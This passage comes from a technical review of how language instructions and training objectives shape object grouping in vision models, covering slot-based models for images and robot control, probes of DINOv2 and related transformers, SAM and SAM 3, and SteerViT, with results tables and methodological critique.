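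Shatter and Gather, which selects among finished slots, scores 22.7 on average. CTRL-O, which starts its slots from the phrase, scores 21.9 with language supervision alone and 28.3 when object centres are added, so most of its advantage seems to come from the centres.

Didolkar and colleagues argue that selection must fail when no slot covers the named object. In one photograph they show, Shatter and Gather marks a skier's shoes when given a phrase about the orange bag on his back. In another, it finds no region for "the lamp". The argument is sound, but given the average scores, such failures are probably either fairly rare or balanced by other errors in CTRL-O. Shatter and Gather also has 36 slots, so an object is less likely to be left without one.

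CTRL-O's slots helped with answering questions about images. Using a version trained with language only, the researchers inserted the cat's slot after the word "cat" in a question such as "What is the color of the cat sitting on the couch?" Accuracy was 60.3%, against 57.7% with the average of DINOSAUR's slots and 58.6% with a CLIP feature for the whole image. This shows that a slot for each noun is useful, but Shatter and Gather, which the researchers didn't include in this test, could also supply one.

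### Slots that start from a robot's command

Such slots suit robots, because a robot usually has a command and only a few objects matter for carrying it out. *STORM* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) initializes its slots from the nouns in the command. For "put the bowl on the stove", a language-processing program extracts "bowl" and "stove", and the system always adds "robot arm". CLIP's text encoder then turns each noun into a vector for one slot.

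STORM first learns to form slots from photographs with text, using feature reconstruction and a contrastive loss much like CTRL-O's. To stop one slot from taking over the image, Chapin and colleagues add a penalty for uneven use of the slots. If *P*ₖ is slot *k*'s share of the patches, the penalty for an image is

$$1 + \frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k \ln P_k$$

STORM's penalty is 0 when all slots are the same size and 1 when one slot takes everything. Tabletop scenes rarely divide so evenly. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), a study of robots that learn from demonstrations, one of seven slots covered 122 of 196 patches, mostly table. If the other six shared the rest equally, the penalty would be 0.31. It would therefore encourage splitting the table between slots, whatever the command, although it has only a tenth of the weight of the reconstruction loss.

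In the second stage, the policy network, which chooses the robot's movements, learns to use the slots to imitate demonstrations. The slot layers keep training on images from the robot, but only with their own visual losses. Chapin and colleagues call this joint training, although they block the policy's loss from reaching the slots.

STORM's slots follow the wording of the command. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "take the bowl off the stove" contain the same nouns, so they give the named slots the same starting values. The policy can tell the two commands apart only because it also receives the whole command separately. The robot's success or failure has no effect on the slots, so if a slot merges the bowl with the stove and the robot keeps missing the bowl as a result, those failures don't correct the slot.

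Chapin and colleagues tested the system on MetaWorld and LIBERO, two sets of simulated tasks, and on four tasks with a real robot arm. These are the success rates in percent, first under the conditions of training and then with new distracting objects, textures or lighting:

| Visual input to the policy | MetaWorld | MetaWorld, changed | LIBERO | LIBERO, changed | Real robot | Real robot, changed |
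|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 74.8 | 52.3 | 89.6 | 83.1 | 55.2 | 41.9 |
| DINOSAUR | 73.2 | 46.0 | 77.3 | 73.2 | 40.1 | 27.2 |
| Frozen DINOv2 patches | 73.8 | 39.6 | 78.9 | 70.3 | 22.0 | 0.1 |
| SAM masks with DINOv2 features | 45.8 | 15.2 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| STORM's slots, frozen after the first stage | 74.4 | 48.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Slots trained from scratch on robot data | 69.0 | 32.5 | – | – | – | – |

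STORM did best throughout, though by very little on MetaWorld under familiar conditions. The LIBERO result is the most convincing, since it covers 90 tasks with 50 trials each. On the real robot, each success rate under familiar conditions comes from 60 trials, so the 15-point gap between STORM and DINOSAUR has a standard error of about 9 points.

Slots trained from scratch on the robot data did worse than plain DINOv2 patches, so having slots isn't enough to make a policy robust. Slot location also matters a great deal. Removing the centre of each slot's mask as an input lowered STORM's success rate on MetaWorld under familiar conditions from 74.8% to 64.4%, well below DINOSAUR's, which was measured with the centres included.

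The difference between STORM and DINOSAUR, which uses no instruction, is the best available estimate of what the nouns contribute. But STORM also uses contrastive training with text, CLIP's pretraining on captioned images and the penalty for uneven slots. Any of these could have made its slots more useful, even if the slots had started from random values at inference.

Training data can also make a large difference. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) tested slots without instructions on the same kinds of real-robot task. A modified DINOSAUR succeeded in 48% of trials after training on COCO and in 56% after training on robot videos, about the same as STORM. But on LIBERO, the version trained on robot videos reached only 77%. The two studies used different policies, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that better training data could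 replace the instruction in some settings but not others.

Slots may also help because there are few of them. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* attributes its gains to this bottleneck: seven slots compete for 196 patches, so no slot can cover the whole image, and the policy can't rely on accidental regularities, such as a background that usually appears with a particular goal position. Some of its slots came to represent the cube, the goal marker and the robot arm without any command.

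*ObjDream* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also initializes its object vectors from the command. A vision-language model reads the command and the first image and lists the relevant objects, and the system keeps this list until the task ends. The object encoder learns from masks and is frozen while the policy trains, so, as in STORM, the robot's success can't change how the encoder groups the scene.

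### Filtering finished slots

*SlotVLA* (Hanyu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses the command only after the slots have formed. The slots start at random in the first frame and carry over from one frame to the next. During training, boxes and masks from simulated scenes supervise the slots. A separate filter compares each slot with the command, scores its relevance and passes the four highest-scoring slots to the policy. For "put the bowl on the stove", these should include the gripper, the bowl and the stove.

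The command selects which four slots the policy receives. For the same video and random start, changing the command does not change the full set of slots or their boundaries.

The filter had mixed effects. Hanyu and colleagues compared it with passing on all 16 or 24 slots, both for slots alone and for slots with additional vectors that represent relations between objects. The success rates in percent, for four groups of ten tasks, were:

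| Task group | Slots alone, all | Slots alone, filtered | With relations, all | With relations, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 77 | 77 | 72 | 86 |
| Spatial | 53 | 48 | 60 | 60 |
| Object | 76 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Long | 11 | 7 | 12 | 31 |

The filter can't return an object that never got its own slot, which is a problem in the long tasks, where scenes have up to 29 objects but the model has only 24 slots. The best slot version succeeded in 31% of these trials, while OpenVLA, a robot model that uses 256 patch vectors instead of slots, succeeded in 56%. If the model initialized its slots from the command, the bowl would at least have a slot assigned to it, though CTRL-O's results show that the slot might still represent something else.

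Other systems bring in the task even later. *Slot-MPC* (2026) plans towards a goal using slots from a SAVi-style model, and combines them with the robot's possible actions only when it predicts what will happen next. *SlotDiT* (2026) forms slots first, then predicts future slots from them, guided by a text instruction. In both, the task changes what the model predicts for the objects but not how it divides the first image.

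### Do the boundaries move?

The best evidence that an instruction moves object boundaries comes from a few pictures. Didolkar and colleagues gave CTRL-O a photograph of a skier with two sets of phrases. When the phrases included "The brown pants worn by the skier" and "The orange bag on the skier's back", the trousers and the bag each got a slot. When the phrase was "Man going down ski slope", one slot covered the entire skier. The image and the trained model were the same in both cases, as with SAVi's green fists. The model also received the phrases before it formed any groups, so this looks like formation.

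Visual Genome has no masks, so the skier result has no score. The researchers also don't show how much the masks vary when the phrases stay the same and only the free slots get new random starts. Calculating Δ from repeated runs under each set of phrases would provide this comparison.

Binding Hits can't replace that test, because a slot can bind to the named mug even if the mug's boundary would have been the same without the phrase. The instruction would then determine which slot gets the mug, which matters to a user who wants to retrieve it but doesn't show whether the instruction changes how the model divides the scene. STORM's success rates are even weaker evidence, because Chapin and colleagues don't compare the masks of one scene under different commands.

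The trousers are also part of the skier, and one fist is part of the pair, so the instruction may only select a level in a hierarchy that the features already contain, as with UnSAMv2. A harder test would be to ask CTRL-O for a whole row of a tiled floor with one phrase and a whole column with another, since a row and a column overlap without either containing the other.

Researchers could separate the effect of the instruction in STORM from that of the extra language training. They would start a trained system's slots from the nouns of an unrelated command, but still give the policy the correct command. If the robot succeeded just as often, the gain over DINOSAUR would have to come from the training. If it failed more often, comparing the masks would show whether the boundaries had moved or the objects had only ended up in different slots.

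## Object grouping inside pretrained vision transformers

CTRL-O's slots start from a phrase, but its DINOv2 encoder receives only the image. The encoder's features for the photograph of the woman at the table are the same whether a user later asks for the mugs, the plate or the shirt, so only a later component can respond to the instruction. Encoders that also receive text are an exception. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) count using the same features whatever the request as an advantage, because one pass through their frozen encoder, the successor to DINOv2, can supply features for several tasks.

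An encoder's fixed features could still be grouped in different ways, just as the same list of people with their streets and ages can be grouped by street or by age. The features could support one division into objects, several, or none, and the encoder's training could affect which.

### A probe for pairs of patches

Li and colleagues use the name IsSameObject for the relation that their probe of patch pairs tests. They froze DINOv2-Large, took the feature vectors *x* and *y* of two patches from one of its layers, and used the object masks of ADE20K to train a probe of the form

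$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\left(x^\top W y + b\right)$$

Here *σ* maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, *W* is a learned symmetric matrix, and *b* is a learned number. Each image has 1,369 patches. In every pass through the data, the researchers drew 64 of them at random and trained on the resulting pairs.

The probe is quadratic: it multiplies entries of *x* by entries of *y*. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted entries of the two vectors, did much worse. To see why, suppose one entry of each patch's vector is 1 on the left mug and −1 on the right mug. The two patches' entries add up to 2 or −2 if the patches are on the same mug and 0 if they are on different mugs, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. But the product is 1 when the patches share a mug and −1 when they don't. Attention multiplies patch vectors in the same way when it compares a query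 with a key, so a transformer could directly use information in this form.

Li and colleagues also tried probes that label each patch separately and then compare the labels. One predicts each patch's category, so it can't separate two mugs. Another assigns each patch to a particular object. Both did worse than the quadratic probe. The features therefore seem to contain more than category information, and the additional information seems easier to recover by comparing patches directly.

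Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The quadratic probe reached 90.2% accuracy at layer 18 of 24, making nearly two-thirds fewer errors than that baseline.

### How much the training objective matters

The same kind of probe did less well on other transformers of this size. Its accuracy was 84.2% on a supervised model trained to name the main object in ImageNet photographs, 82.9% on CLIP, and 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. MAE's result is below the 77.2% that Li and colleagues got from a threshold on the distance between two patch vectors. The architecture alone evidently doesn't produce a grouping that this probe can recover.

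The size of these gaps is less certain. To give every model the same grid of patches, Li and colleagues enlarged the images for some of them. CLIP received each image as several crops, while DINOv2 received it whole. An object that spans two crops is harder to recognise as one thing, so some of DINOv2's lead over CLIP may come from the cropping.

In two other studies, the objectives rank differently. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. They ran the same 1,020 trials on each model, using a small network trained on about 30,000 other pairs of dots to read the answer from the model's last layer. The students were right 90% of the time, where guessing would score 50% because half the trials had the answer "same".

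Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, tested for object grouping without training a probe. They compared pairs of patches on one object with pairs on two objects of the same category, such as two zebras, and matched the pairs for distance and direction. Neither category nor distance could therefore distinguish the two kinds of pair. They scored each measure by its AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. Plain similarity between patch features reached only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models. The attention weights of one well-chosen head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) did better in every model.

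| Training | Li and colleagues, best layer (%) | Adeli and colleagues, last layer (%) | Sabri and colleagues, best attention head (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | – | 91.9 | 0.81 |
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 0.80 |
| DINO | – | 76.5 | 0.63 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | – | 0.78 |
| Supervised | 84.2 | 70.6–72.2 | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 80.7 | 0.81 |
| No information | 72.6 | 50 | 0.50 |

DINOv2 does well in all three tests, but MAE moves from last place to joint first. MAE's change is puzzling because a head's comparison of query and key is roughly a quadratic form, which the probe could in principle have learned. The tests also differ in model size (large for Li and colleagues, base for the others), layers and pairs. Whatever the reason, a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing, and it's unsafe to conclude that training by reconstruction prevents grouping.

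These models also differ in their training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the objective. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* by training DINO with and without one additional loss, keeping the images and all other settings the same. The loss trains the student network to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both use it.

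In a base-sized model, adding the loss changed what a patch on a window most resembled, from other window-like structures to the whole building. When the researchers used the features to track objects through videos, the version with the loss swapped the masks of two overlapping dogs more often than the version without it.

In a numerical test, Weng and colleagues cut a piece out of an image and matched its patches to the full image. Adding the loss lowered the share of patches matched to the right region by 16.9 percentage points in the base model but raised it by 3.3 points in the large one. The evidence about groups comes mostly from example pictures, but it clearly shows that grouping depends on training, and the direction of the effect depends on model size.

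### Removing the signal

A probe can recover information that the network itself never uses. To test whether DINOv2 uses IsSameObject, Li and colleagues interfered with it at layer 18. They used the probe's matrix to extract the component of each patch's vector that carries the relation, then shuffled these components among the patches of the image. A patch of mug might end up with the component of a patch of table, while the rest of its vector stayed in place. They then retrained simple segmentation readouts on part of ADE20K and also measured DINO's own training loss:

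| Components shuffled | Mean IoU by category | Mean IoU by object | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |

The score for segmentation by object fell by a fifth and the score for segmentation by category by about a ninth, as expected if the component mainly helps to tell individual objects apart. Giving every patch the average component of its annotated object raised the object score to 37.0, while the category score slipped to 43.6. The higher loss suggests that the grouping is useful for DINO's training task.

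Shuffling any large part of the features would probably reduce performance somewhat, though. Shuffling an unrelated component of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to grouping. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between the grouping and performance on later tasks.

Sabri and colleagues did include such a comparison when they edited a single head in DINOv2. In that head, part of each key encodes where its patch lies, and the query determines which location scores highest. The researchers describe this preference with five numbers per patch:

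$$F(r,c) = \alpha r + \beta c + \gamma r^2 + \delta c^2 + \epsilon rc$$

where *r* and *c* are the row and column of a location. The squared terms allow the score to peak in the middle of the image, for instance around one of two people standing side by side. Different parts of one person tend to have similar preferences, even when a head and a torso look nothing alike.

In 215 photographs with several people, Sabri and colleagues replaced the five numbers of a patch on person A with those of a patch on person B. The head's attention then moved from A towards B. A random change to the query, equal in size but leaving the five numbers unchanged, had little effect. This is good evidence that the five numbers control where the head draws its information from. But later heads that also separate individuals still attended more to A, so the edit didn't reassign the patch to B across the whole network.

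### Distance and category

An accuracy of 90% could hide a lot, because two random patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance *d* between two patches of one object, counted in patches. The probability falls with distance and then levels off:

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

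For DINOv3-Large on COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The fitted floor *c* was about 0.43, and the fitted length *λ* was about 5.5, meaning that the part that depends on distance shrinks to 37% of its starting value after 5.5 patches. CLIP gave similar values, with *λ* about 7.6 and *c* about 0.42. MAE's signal was too close to chance to fit a curve.

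Distance also explains most of the difficulty with large objects. On ADE20K, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. When Singal compared pairs at the same distance, the probe gave nearly the same probabilities for objects of different sizes. The probe may therefore group each patch of a long table with the next but classify the table's two ends as separate objects.

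Some of this decay may come from the probe. Nearby patches share an object far more often than distant ones, and patch features encode position, so a probe can learn to give distant pairs low scores. Singal balanced the numbers of same-object and different-object pairs in training, but not their distances. The decay appeared with three kinds of probe, so it is unlikely to depend on one formula, but all three learned from the same kind of pairs. Training a probe on pairs matched for distance, like those of Sabri and colleagues, would show how much of the decay remains.

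The probe also tends to merge objects of the same category. It was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two mugs than at separating a mug from a plate. The gap persisted when Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size, and it was about twice as large as the gap for plain feature similarity. Singal thinks the floor in the formula reflects this preference for categories. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from four layers in each of two models, where the floor and the gap tend to rise and fall together.

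DINOv2 merges similar objects more in some layers than in others. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers the probe grouped patches by surface appearance, in middle layers it mostly separated the individual cars, and in the last layers it put the red cars together. A patch's position also became harder to recover over those last layers. Two identical cars differ only in position, so a network that discards position has to merge them.

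### Other divisions in the same features

Singal also paired patches on a part, such as the handle of a mug, with patches on the rest of the object. The probe grouped these pairs as often as it grouped two patches of the whole object. But the probe was trained on masks of whole objects, which put the handle and the mug together, so this result doesn't show that DINOv2 treats them as one thing. A probe trained on masks of parts might have separated them using the same features.

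Suppose a knife with a wooden handle lies on a wooden board, and each patch's vector has one entry for the object (1 for the knife, −1 for the board) and another for the material (1 for wood, −1 for metal).

| Patch | Code | Product with the handle, object entry | Product with the handle, material entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Blade | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Board | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

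A probe trained on objects would learn a matrix *W* that keeps the first entry, and it would group the handle with the blade. A probe trained on materials would keep the second entry and group the handle with the board. Both probes would be perfectly accurate. No single hierarchy of parts and wholes could contain both groupings, because they overlap and neither fits inside the other.

Real features seem to allow something similar. *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trained one linear probe per relation on pairs of annotated regions. DINOv2's AUC was 0.835 for two regions made of the same material, 0.945 for two regions on the same flat surface, and 0.844 for two pieces of one object whose middle is hidden behind something else. It was 0.958 for a shadow and the object that casts it, which few people would outline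 as one thing.

The best layer depended on the relation being probed. In a DINOv2 model with 40 layers, layer 23 was best for recovering material, and the last layer was best for deciding whether one object supports another. Zhan and colleagues gave the probes complete regions, so their results show that the features can be used to sort regions in several ways, but don't show that the features contain the boundaries of those regions.

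Clustering gives more direct evidence because it has to form the groups. Sabri and colleagues clustered DINOv2's patches in 1,587 COCO photographs with repeated objects, once by the final features and once by the five numbers from the selected head, using the same frozen network and clustering method. FG-ARI was 0.289 for the final features, which tend to merge objects of the same category, and 0.615 for the five numbers. The researchers used labelled images to choose the head and a radius for the clustering. The five numbers also left the background in fragments, which FG-ARI doesn't measure, so they don't provide complete masks.

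High probe accuracy shows that a probe can recover one division of the scene from the features. It doesn't show that the model has no other division, or that this one is the model's default. Probes are more informative in comparisons. If the probe, labels and images stay the same and only the encoder changes, any difference in accuracy has to come from the encoder. The reverse experiment would keep the encoder and train one probe on ADE20K's part masks and another on its object masks. If both did well at the same layer, whether a handle is grouped with its mug would depend on the probe.

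### Longer training and fine-tuning

The grouping can also change while the objective stays the same. Siméoni and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 model and found that its classification accuracy kept rising, while segmentation from its patch features got worse after about 200,000 steps. At that point, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a clean region. By 600,000 steps, many irrelevant patches elsewhere in the image were also similar to it.

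Their remedy, Gram anchoring, constrains only the similarities between patches. If *X*_S holds the current network's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and *X*_G those of an earlier version, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

Each entry of *XX*ᵀ is the similarity of two patches, and the loss adds up the squared changes in these similarities. The loss stays at zero if all the vectors rotate together, but rises if, for example, a patch of mug starts to resemble the table. Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. With the best version, mean IoU on ADE20K rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (88.2% before, 88.0% after).

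The same technique can transfer a grouping from one model to another. Adeli and colleagues fine-tuned four supervised models to keep classifying ImageNet photographs while matching DINOv3's patch similarities. Accuracy on the two-dot trials rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points. Classification therefore doesn't seem to prevent good grouping, although it may do little to encourage it.

Fine-tuning for classification alone can make the grouping worse. *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer whose patch similarities became noisier after such fine-tuning, which made regions harder to distinguish. Fine-tuning on a task with spatial labels made its patch features much easier to separate with a linear probe. In *Spec²R* (2026), a different kind of fine-tuning made the features of supervised transformers follow objects more closely in visualisations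 and improved the matching of corresponding points on different objects in the same category.

The change that looks most like a new task producing new groups comes from *RelateAnything* (2026), a model that predicts how objects in an image relate. Before fine-tuning on relations, the feature of a patch where a person touches an object matched the whole person. Afterwards, it matched the hand and the object. This new grouping is useful for deciding whether someone is holding a mug, but outlining the person would require the original grouping.

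## Instructions in segmentation models, image encoders and vision-language models

Fine-tuning can teach an encoder to group a hand with the mug it holds, but the encoder then does so in every photograph. A user who wants the hand and mug first and the whole person later needs a model that takes instructions. How much an instruction can affect the grouping depends on where it enters the model, because components that run before that point produce the same output for a given image whatever the instruction.

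### A click in the mask decoder

In Mintun and colleagues' model SAM, a click affects only the steps after the image encoder, which outputs a 64 × 64 grid of feature vectors. SAM converts the click into a vector that records its position and whether it marks the object or the background. The mask decoder receives this vector, the image features and one learned output vector for each mask it produces. Each of the decoder's two layers uses attention to update the click and output vectors from the image features, and then to update the image features from those vectors. The click therefore changes the decoder's copy of the image features.

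At the end, the decoder enlarges its copy, converts each output vector into a list of weights *w*, and computes a score for every location *u*:

$$\text{score}(u) = w^\top f(u)$$

Here *f*(*u*) is the feature vector at *u*, and the mask consists of the locations with a positive score.

Different weights could produce different boundaries even if *f* never changed. In the earlier example of a knife with a wooden handle on a wooden board, the feature vectors were (1, 1) for the handle, (1, −1) for the blade and (−1, 1) for the board. The first entry represents the object and the second the material. The weights (1, 0) give positive scores to the handle and the blade, so the mask covers the knife. The weights (0, 1) give positive scores to the handle and the board, so the mask covers everything made of wood. A model with fixed image features can therefore form different groups for different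 instructions, even groups that don't fit into one hierarchy.

SAM probably makes little use of this freedom. To build its training set, Mintun and colleagues placed 1,024 clicks on each image and another 2,048 on zoomed-in crops. Each click produced three masks, which gives about 9,200 candidates per image, and about 100 remained after the researchers removed unreliable masks and duplicates. Many clicks seem to lead to the same few masks, as we would expect if a click mostly selects among regions that the features already separate. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers removed some masks for poor quality. The duplicate filter also compared bounding boxes, so it would have hidden small shifts in a boundary.

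SAM offers three masks per click because a single mask would be an average of the valid answers. Suppose the correct mask for a click on the woman's shirt is the shirt in half the training examples and the whole woman in the other half. A pixel on her face should then be 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. If the model has a single output and training minimises squared error, the best value for that pixel is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 every time. (SAM uses other losses, but they also lead to averaging.) If the model has several outputs and training corrects only the best one, one output can specialise in shirts and another in people, and the best output's error falls to 0.

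SAM's confidence score for each mask estimates its overlap with the annotated mask. Since the click doesn't show what the user wants, the score can reflect only the image and what was common in the training data. Mintun and colleagues therefore also evaluate SAM on whichever of its three masks best fits the annotation. A second click usually makes clear what the user wants, so SAM then returns a single mask from a fourth output used only in this case.

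### Words in SAM 3

SAM 3 also computes its image features once, without the prompt. A fusion encoder of six transformer blocks then updates these features using the vectors of a noun phrase or an example box. A decoder searches the updated features with 200 query vectors, each of which can propose one object. The words therefore affect the features after the image encoder has finished but before the decoder proposes any objects.

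SAM has to return a mask for every click, but the object named in a phrase may not be in the image. Carion and colleagues therefore split the score of each proposal into two factors:

$$p(\text{match}) = p(\text{match} \mid \text{concept present}) \cdot p(\text{concept present})$$

If someone types "teapot" and the photograph has only mugs, one mug might score 0.6 on the first factor. If the probability that the photograph contains a teapot is 0.02, the mug's final score is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, and the model returns nothing.

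Phrases can be ambiguous too. A "mirror" may or may not include its frame, and annotators disagree about such cases. Without special treatment, SAM 3 tended to return both versions, each with about half its confidence. Carion and colleagues added two "experts" and trained only the better one on each example, much as in SAM. Another small component predicts which expert is right for a given phrase and image. The addition reduced overlapping detections by 15%. It changes the scores of the proposals but not their masks, so it only selects among them. The benchmark for SAM 3 also has annotations from three expert annotators per phrase and accepts more than one valid reading, which partly provides the multiple answer keys needed for cases like the stack of chairs.

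SAM 3 also allows a harder test of fixed features than SAM. Its designers' list of concepts includes materials and patterns as well as objects, so a user could type "knife" and then "wood" for the same photograph. If both masks were right, they would overlap at the handle but neither would contain the other, even though both came from the same encoder features.

The latest successor, Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), takes the same prompts as its predecessor but tracks objects in video twice as fast. Because it processes up to 16 objects in one pass, a mug's mask could now depend on which other objects the user is tracking, though probably only slightly.

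Meta also describes a conflict between two of the model's tasks. Finding every mug requires features that are similar for all mugs, but following one mug through a video requires features that distinguish it from the others. Meta therefore built a separate detector and tracker that share one image encoder. So the same features can support two opposed groupings if the later components are different, although the encoder may have needed training on both tasks for its features to contain the necessary information.

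### Masks without a prompt

A segmentation model can also produce all its masks in advance and let a later component choose among them. Rubinstein and colleagues compared such masks with those of slot-based models. On MOVi-E, SAM reached an mBO of 69.7, and HQES, a segmentation model trained on about 151,000 images with masks, reached 63.8. The best slot-based model, the retrained DINOSAUR of Didolkar and colleagues, reached 29.9. The gap in FG-ARI was smaller, with 84.7 for SAM, 87.2 for HQES and 71.1 for the retrained DINOSAUR.

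These results show that training on masks gives much better outlines, but the outlines may still depend on a task, because SAM and HQES learned what to count as an object from their training masks.

Rubinstein and colleagues then used the masks to make the cut-outs described earlier, which remove misleading backgrounds. Their method, OCCAM, has CLIP classify every cut-out and keeps the answer for one of them. They tried two rules for choosing that cut-out. The first uses the average uncertainty of five CLIP models about each cut-out. The second picks the cut-out for which CLIP gives the highest probability to the correct label. The second rule can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing the correct label, but it gives an idea of how well the system would do if choosing the mask were not a problem.

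These are the accuracies in percent with HQES masks. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which paste birds and cars onto different backgrounds, they refer to the worst combination of object and background:

| Test set | Whole image | Mask chosen by uncertainty | Mask chosen with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet-9, mixed backgrounds | 91.9 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
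| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6 | 60.4 | 68.0 |

Using the right mask raises accuracy on every test set. The practical rule gives smaller gains and lowers accuracy on ImageNet-9. A simpler rule, which keeps the cut-out that a single CLIP model is most confident about, gives 78.6% accuracy on Waterbirds, lower than using the whole image.

The true-label rule could make the masks look better than they are, though. If an image has ten useless masks and CLIP chooses between two classes at random for each, at least one choice will be right in 1,023 of 1,024 cases, and the rule will select it. Rubinstein and colleagues checked for this on Waterbirds, where the true outline of each bird is known. The rule selected something other than the bird in only 5 of 100 sampled images, and the true outlines gave an accuracy of 96.7%, close to the rule's 96.0%. The Waterbirds result therefore seems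 sound, but the perfect score on UrbanCars, which also has only two classes, is less certain without a similar check.

A different task would require a different choice from the same masks, but the segmentation model would not have to draw a new boundary. The classifier needs the cut-out of the bird to identify the bird, and the background to determine whether the scene is on land or water.

### Text inside the image encoder

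To let words change the image features themselves, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, insert text into a pretrained transformer. Their model, SteerViT, keeps DINOv2's weights frozen and adds a new attention layer to every second block. In these layers, each patch supplies a query, and the words of a phrase supply the keys and values. If *Z* stands for the patch vectors at layer *ℓ* and *H* for the word vectors, the update is

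$$Z^{(\ell+1)} = Z^{(\ell)} + \tanh(\alpha_\ell)\cdot \mathrm{Attention}\left(Z^{(\ell)}, H\right)$$

The learned number *α* starts at 0, and since tanh(0) = 0, the model is identical to DINOv2 when training begins. Training then increases the influence of the text as far as this helps the model mark the patches that a phrase refers to. The training data are 2.28 million image-phrase pairs with masks.

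Earlier models also used this idea. *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis* (2023) ran a transformer twice and fed task-relevant features from the first pass back into the second. *Question Aware Vision Transformer* (2024) mixed the question into the image encoder of a vision-language model. Ruthardt and colleagues mention several other models, each built for a single purpose such as reading documents or ranking search results.

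SteerViT's attention follows the phrase it is given. The researchers joined photographs in groups of four and measured how well the attention map of the encoder's summary vector matched the mask of a named object. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect match, was 14.3% for DINOv2 and 50.2% for SteerViT. In one example, DINOv2's map was strongest on a pony and an aeroplane, while SteerViT's map moved to a barely visible person in one corner when the phrase was "person". The original attention layers were frozen, so their maps changed only because the patch vectors they received had changed.

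The patch vectors also reflect the instruction. A linear readout that scores each patch separately can outline the object that a long description refers to, with a mean IoU of 70.6% on RefCOCOg, a standard test set. This is good evidence that the text separates the named object from everything else, but weaker evidence that it regroups the scene, because SteerViT might only mark the relevant patches and leave all other relations between patches unchanged. Researchers could test this by applying the pair probe of Li and colleagues to SteerViT's features. If the probe grouped the shirt with the woman's face given "the woman" but separated them given "the striped shirt", the phrase would have changed the grouping.

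Ruthardt and colleagues also tested how much depends on inserting the text early. The following scores are for classifying dogs, birds and cars by type, outlining a named category on ADE20K, finding other images with the same small object, and telling individual objects apart (one mug from all other mugs, for instance) with a detailed description:

| Version | Classification | ADE20K | Small objects | Individual objects |
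|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without text | 89.0 | 53.7 | 43.7 | 29.6 |
| SteerViT | 87.7 | 55.4 | 96.0 | 58.1 |
| Text only after the last layer | 91.8 | 55.5 | 93.3 | 36.6 |
| Text in every second block, no gate | 83.5 | 55.3 | 94.6 | 47.1 |

Adding the text after the last layer works almost as well as adding it early for outlining categories and finding small objects. DINOv2's fixed features evidently contain enough information for a later component to pick out the named thing. Early text matters mainly for fine distinctions and for weaker encoders such as MAE, whose score for small objects was 41.0 with late text and 74.9 with early text.

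The loss in general quality looks small. Classification falls by 1.3 points, and reducing the gates to 60% strength at the time of use more than recovers the average loss. But the phrases in these tests suited the task, such as "dog" for classifying dog breeds. A stricter test is to give the model the phrase for a different object. This lowered SteerViT's average accuracy at finding small objects from 96.0% to 47.7%, still slightly above DINOv2's 43.7%. The accuracy of SAM 3's intermediate features fell from 93.3% to 28.3%, not far above the 20% expected by chance. So SteerViT seems to preserve most of what the phrase leaves out, while SAM 3 discards much of it after fusion. But this varies by scene. In street scenes, SteerViT with the wrong phrase scored 34.4%, against 47.6% for DINOv2.

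Vague phrases can also make a model worse at telling individual objects apart. Given only a category such as "mug", SteerViT scored 27.9 on this, slightly below DINOv2's 29.6.

### A question in a vision-language model

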